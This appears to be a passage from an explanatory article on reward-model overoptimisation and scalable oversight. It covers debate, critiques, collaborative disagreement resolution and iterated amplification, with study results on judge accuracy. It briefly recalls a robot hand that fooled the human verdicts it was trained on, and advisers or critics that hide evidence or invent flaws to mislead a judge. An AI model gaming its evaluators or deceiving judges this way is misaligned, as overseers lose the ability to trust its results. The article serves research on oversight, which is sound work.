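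Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons soon add very little. With p equal to 1, the limit is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so five hundred times as many comparisons raise it by only 37%. The logarithm also gives a rule for how far to train. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can raise K by about ln 10, or 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by training small reward models on the verdicts of a much larger one, which had 70 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, had the small models choose the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded each model's best result. The results grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), even when random errors reversed a third of the verdicts. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the pattern of diminishing returns.

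The judge was a model whose verdicts defined the right answer, so the experiment could not include any bias shared by human judges. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They name human preferences and policy training as next steps.

Besides collecting new comparisons and limiting K, developers can train several reward models and trust a high score only if the models agree, or lower the score when it is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that such methods reduce the problem. All of them address differences between the reward model and the expert's verdicts, so none would have corrected the robot hand, where the verdicts themselves were wrong.

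### Helping the judge

To correct wrong verdicts, someone has to change what the expert sees or how she decides. The white lines in the video of the robot hand were a simple way to do this, but the designers had to notice the trick before they could add them. Researchers are now looking for more general ways to help the expert. This work is called *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

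An AI model can help by pointing out flaws before the expert decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies in which such critiques helped people find mistakes in summaries and code. But a critic can also invent mistakes, and an expert who could not find the real ones alone may not be able to tell which are real.

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge decides who is right. Each model has a reason to expose the other's errors. If one claimed that the robot hand was holding the object, the other could ask for a side view, and the expert would only have to look. Earlier experiments compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate with the single adviser, and that when the adviser was a person, many of the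 errors arose because the adviser hid the relevant evidence.

The most recent results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take specialist knowledge to judge.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, on related subtopics | 50.6% | 58.4% |
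| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The first improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one on related subtopics could easily be. Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time. The two AI judges, both weaker than the debaters, started out much more accurate than the people. The debate helped one of them and seems to have hurt the other. Most other settings with AI judges showed no gain comparable to the one for people.

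Debate may be too hard for a weak judge, because she still has to resist the more persuasive side. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together instead. They narrow their disagreement to a simple point on which everything else depends, and the judge checks only that point. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by 27.5% in the best case. The method is meant for judges who are much weaker than the models.

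*Iterated amplification*, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, also divides a hard question in advance, and combines the answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard one. This works only if the expert can judge the parts. She may be able to check one line of a calculation, or whether a quotation appears in a story. But in a robot swarm, the parts are the movements of individual robots, which she cannot judge.

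If assisted verdicts are to train a policy, they also have to be better rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this by having a weaker judge score a stronger model's answers after a debate, after hearing a single adviser, or after seeing only the answer. The study finds that debate helps. When the judge is an AI model, such scores cost far less than human verdicts, but they can be brittle, according to the study. Debate made the verdicts worse for Claude Sonnet 4, so it matters to test each judge before training on its verdicts.
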